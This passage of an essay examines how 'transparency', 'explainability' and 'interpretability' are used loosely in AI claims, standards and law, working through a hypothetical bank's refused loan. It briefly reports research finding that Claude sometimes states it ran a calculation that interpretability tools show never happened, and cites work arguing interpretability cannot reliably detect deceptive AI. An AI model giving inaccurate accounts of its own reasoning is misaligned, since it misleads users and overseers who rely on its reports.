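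In 2026 the firm signed a more careful document, a letter from a group of companies. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open-weight AI can strengthen competition and reduce risk. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, it says that open weights let researchers and developers "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". People can examine a model's behaviour without understanding its internal logic. The claim at least describes something outsiders can do, though legislators may still disagree about how much safety this provides.

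### Published methods and explanation features

A developer can be very open about how it made a model without understanding the result. In the Lords inquiry, a witness said of a company's openness, "We publish all our methods and all our papers", and added that the company had not released all its trained models, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Nothing in this answer is misleading, but a committee member could easily conclude that someone understood those models. Another laboratory that followed the published method exactly would get a second network that nobody could understand.

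*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access that such answers tend to blur. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. *White-box* access includes weights and activations, and lets the auditor interpret the model more thoroughly. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about training and deployment, such as the methodology and code. The paper presents white-box access as making better audits possible. An auditor who receives the weights still has to interpret the model, and documents alone are not enough to start doing so.

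Explanation features can lead to a different mistake. Capps, the head of Howso (formerly Diveplane), said the company uses a type of AI that provides "transparency, explainability, and attribution" (WRAL TechWire, 2023). The method is *instance-based learning*, which bases an answer on stored examples similar to the new case. If the bank used it, the system might find the 20 past applicants most like the new one and refuse the loan because 15 of them had failed to repay. It could then show the loan officer those 20 records.

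The company has a better basis for its claim than most chatbot developers do, because the listed records did produce the answer. "Attribution" is a fair description. "Explainability" is only partly fair, since the officer learns which cases mattered but not why the system treated them as similar. If the system counts two people as similar mainly because they live on the same street, the bank has the same fault as before, and the 20 records might not reveal it. "Transparency" could mean several things here, and a buyer would have to ask which one the company means.

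For a neural network with a separate explanation tool, even the attribution may be wrong, so having an explanation feature proves much less. If IEEE finishes P2976, certification could make this worse, because a system labelled "strongly explainable" will sound as if its explanations are true. Their truth will depend on whether the standard requires tests of faithfulness.

### A traced circuit and a page of reasoning

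Interpretability researchers have had successes, and people tend to generalise from them. Until recently, language models often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated this error in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The lab had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in the network and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the researchers asked the model which number was bigger, some of the strongest activity was at positions associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses.

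That suggested an explanation: 9/11 comes after 9/9 in a calendar, and verse 11 after verse 9 in a chapter. The researchers suppressed the activity related to dates and Bible verses, and the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes on If Anyone Builds It that he started applauding at the demonstration because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly. He also points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

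The intervention is good evidence about one mistake. A company that called the model "interpretable" because of it would also be making a claim about all the model's other answers, and researchers would have to repeat the work for those. Headline writers can overgeneralize in the same way. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* sounds as if the work is finished, although the circuit diagrams in question leave out much of what the model does. In the article, an IBM researcher makes the more modest claim that interpretability "helps us understand" why a model reached a decision.

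Specialists have become more cautious about claiming that a model can be fully understood. A developer who still promises this is promising something that one of the field's leading teams has stopped pursuing. In a talk on 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that his team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to work it could test on practical tasks. His *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) argues that the methods make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and that it is hard to prove that a model contains no deception.

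Reasoning text is the easiest of these things to mistake for an understanding of the model, because anyone can read it and products often label it with a word such as "thinking". Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, told Fortune (2025) that Claude sometimes claims to have run a calculation when "our interpretability techniques reveal no evidence at all of this having occurred". Fortune describes related behaviour, in which the model worked from a wrong hint, as lying to please the user. "Lying" is a strong word for what the researchers found, which was a mismatch between the text and the computation. The hint studies suggest that this mismatch is common, so a developer can truthfully say that customers see the text the model writes before answering, but not that they see how it decides.

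### One refused loan and four pieces of evidence

Suppose the first applicant, whom the bank refused because of her street, complains. The bank's staff believe they have already explained the decision, because they have four things in their files.

The *documentation pack* describes the training data, the error rates, the cut-off and the network's known limits. It does not mention streets, because nobody at the bank knew about them.

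The *list of top factors* comes from an analysis of 10,000 past applications, in which engineers averaged how far each input moved the score. Missed payments moved it by 1.5 points on average. The street moved it by 6 points, but for only 200 people, so its average was 200 × 6 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12 points, which put it at the bottom of the list. The software that writes the letters picks the factors near the top of the list that apply to the applicant. She had missed three payments, so her letter gave those as the reason.

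The bank now uses the two-parameter formula, called the *scorecard*, to imitate the network. With a cut-off of 6, it agrees with the network on 920 of 1,000 past applications. The applicant's four years in her job add 8 points and her three missed payments subtract 9, so she scores −1 and the scorecard correctly predicts a refusal. It also predicts that with no missed payments she would have scored 8 and got the loan, but the network would still have refused her.

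The *partial circuit analysis* identifies a part of the network that responds to missed payments. When the engineers switched this part off, most applicants with missed payments got higher scores, as predicted. Her score did not change, but the engineers reported only the average.

| What the bank has | What it supports | What it does not support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation pack | Transparency under ISO/IEC 22989, and user level 1 under IEEE 7001 | Intrinsic interpretability under TS 6254 | Why the network refused her or anyone else |
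| List of top factors | An explanation under the TS 6254 draft, as a justification | Faithfulness, NIST's "explanation accuracy", or ISO/IEC 22989's explainability for her result | Whether the factors affected a particular score, and how they combine |
| Scorecard | Intrinsic interpretability and simulatability of the *scorecard* | The same properties for the network | What the network uses, and why the two disagree on 80 applications |
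| Partial circuit analysis | Mechanistic interpretability, in the causal sense, for one circuit | Explainability to the applicant under TS 6254, or an understanding of the whole network | Every other route from the application to the score |

The last three items all point to missed payments, but they are not independent evidence, as a manager could wrongly assume. The engineers built the scorecard from factors near the top of the list and used the same list to choose which circuit to trace. All three items therefore depend on one average, which hides the people who have reason to complain.

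None of the four would satisfy the Court of Justice, which requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the applicant's own data. A much smaller investigation would come closer. The engineers could replace each of the ten values the network receives about her with a typical one, rerunning the network each time, then do the same for all 45 possible pairs in case two causes overlap. After these 55 runs, they would know that changing the street alone raises her score above the cut-off, and the bank could truthfully tell her so. The engineers could still miss a cause that involves three or more features, and they would not know how the network represents streets.

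### Fixing the words or fixing the claims

A shared vocabulary is the obvious remedy, but an early attempt shows that it is hard to agree on one. In January 2023 the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, invited people from companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss early drafts of ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254. According to *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, they spent most of the time on definitions and produced four for the three terms "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability".

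Two of the four were for "explainability". The one labelled "policy" required useful explanatory information for stakeholders, which could include basic training in algorithms. The one labelled "algorithms" required a system to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". The bank could use its documentation pack to argue that it met the first, but its letter would make it fail the second. Participants also wanted the information provided for transparency to be "faithful", though they debated whether "truthful" was the better word.

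The published TS 6254 has a single definition of explainability, which contains neither the labels nor the word "correctly". Workshop participants had noticed the main ambiguity almost three years before publication, but the committee still chose wording that covers both meanings. One contributor to the online discussion wanted to call a model interpretable only if subject experts could fairly easily predict its outputs. Adam Leon Smith, who was helping to develop the standards, promised to pass this on but expected other experts to object. Even a vocabulary that everyone accepted would not change the wording of existing laws or of thousands of published papers.

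Using separate terms for separate properties is more promising, because people don't have to agree on what "explainability" means. "Closed" and "opaque" already distinguish the two kinds of black box, and "rationale" and "justification" distinguish the two kinds of reason. A buyer can ask a supplier whether its letters contain rationales, and the supplier has to answer yes or no. But new terms also become vague once they are popular. For example, "mechanistic interpretability" was first used to exclude certain methods that it now often covers.

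A third approach keeps the words but requires anyone who uses them to state what the claim is about, who it is for, what question it answers, what evidence supports it and how much it covers. The table compares Andreessen Horowitz's claim with one the bank could make if it adopted the method of changing an application and rerunning the network.

| | Andreessen Horowitz in 2023 | The bank |
|---|---|---|
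| Object | "AI models", apparently all of them | The scoring network, without the loan officers who use it |
| Audience | Not stated | Refused applicants |
| Question | What is the logic behind the model's conclusions? | Which single change would have led to a loan? |
| Evidence | Unnamed "recent advancements" | A rerun for every letter, and interviews in which 45 of 60 applicants could name the change |
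| Coverage | No exceptions stated | 870 of 1,000 refusals; in the other 130, no single change was enough |

The bank's version is longer and less impressive, but an auditor could check every line. Carmack might have hesitated to sign the other version if he had seen that three of its five entries were blank or unlimited. A developer using this method can still choose an easy question or a flattering sample, and a customer may not realise that a harder question was available. Interviewing applicants also costs money, which would matter more to a small lender than to a large one.

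The evidence also has to stay consistent over time. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) observe that companies tend to produce explanations one at a time, by different methods, and that these can contradict each other. They propose keeping a permanent record for each model. It contains observations of what the model did, a readable substitute for the model that agrees with all of them, rules for revising the substitute when a new observation contradicts it, and enough documentation for outsiders to check the work. Staff would use this record to answer questions from developers, auditors or customers.

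The idea comes from *constructive empiricism*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to fit what people observe but need not truly describe what they cannot observe. Müller and colleagues therefore do not claim that the substitute represents the network's true reasoning. This use of an imitation is more modest than the one Rudin criticised, but the requirement to match every observation is stricter than usual. The bank's scorecard would fail that requirement because of the 80 disagreements.

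What the engineers can learn from such a record depends on which observations it includes. If the bank recorded only past applications, the engineers might patch the scorecard with rules about job history and never notice the street. If they also recorded a rerun of her application with a clean payment history, the scorecard would predict a loan where the network refused one, and they would have to find out why. Müller and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that classifies data in tables, which is close to the bank's case but far from a large language model. They assume that the model does not change, so a bank that retrained its network every few months would have to recheck the whole record each time.

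### Why laws and committees keep loose words

Legislators and standards committees have good reasons to keep their definitions general. A law has to last for decades and cover systems that nobody has built yet. If the EU had defined "meaningful information about the logic involved" as a list of weights when it wrote the GDPR, the definition would have suited the simple scoring formulas of the time, but it would now let a bank with a neural network comply by printing out several million numbers. The Court of Justice was able to reject that kind of answer because the word "meaningful" let it consider why the person needed the information.

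Precise rules are also easier to satisfy without achieving anything. A lender that must name four factors can comply with a list that doesn't help the applicant. If the rule instead requires a meaningful explanation, the lender has to consider whether a court would find its letter useful.

Committees often have to accept loose wording to publish a document at all. Delegations that disagree about the words can all vote for an umbrella term such as the one in TS 6254. A stricter text might have been better, but it might never have been published.

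The GDPR took effect in 2018, but the Court did not explain what "meaningful" required until 2025. In the meantime, companies had to guess, and most people who received a useless explanation presumably gave up.

A court or regulator can eventually decide what a vague legal duty means, but usually neither does this for a company's vague claim about its own product. Customers have to interpret the claim themselves, often with less technical knowledge than the company has. The arguments for loose wording in a statute therefore don't justify it in a brochure or in evidence to Parliament, where the developer already knows which model it tested and what it found.
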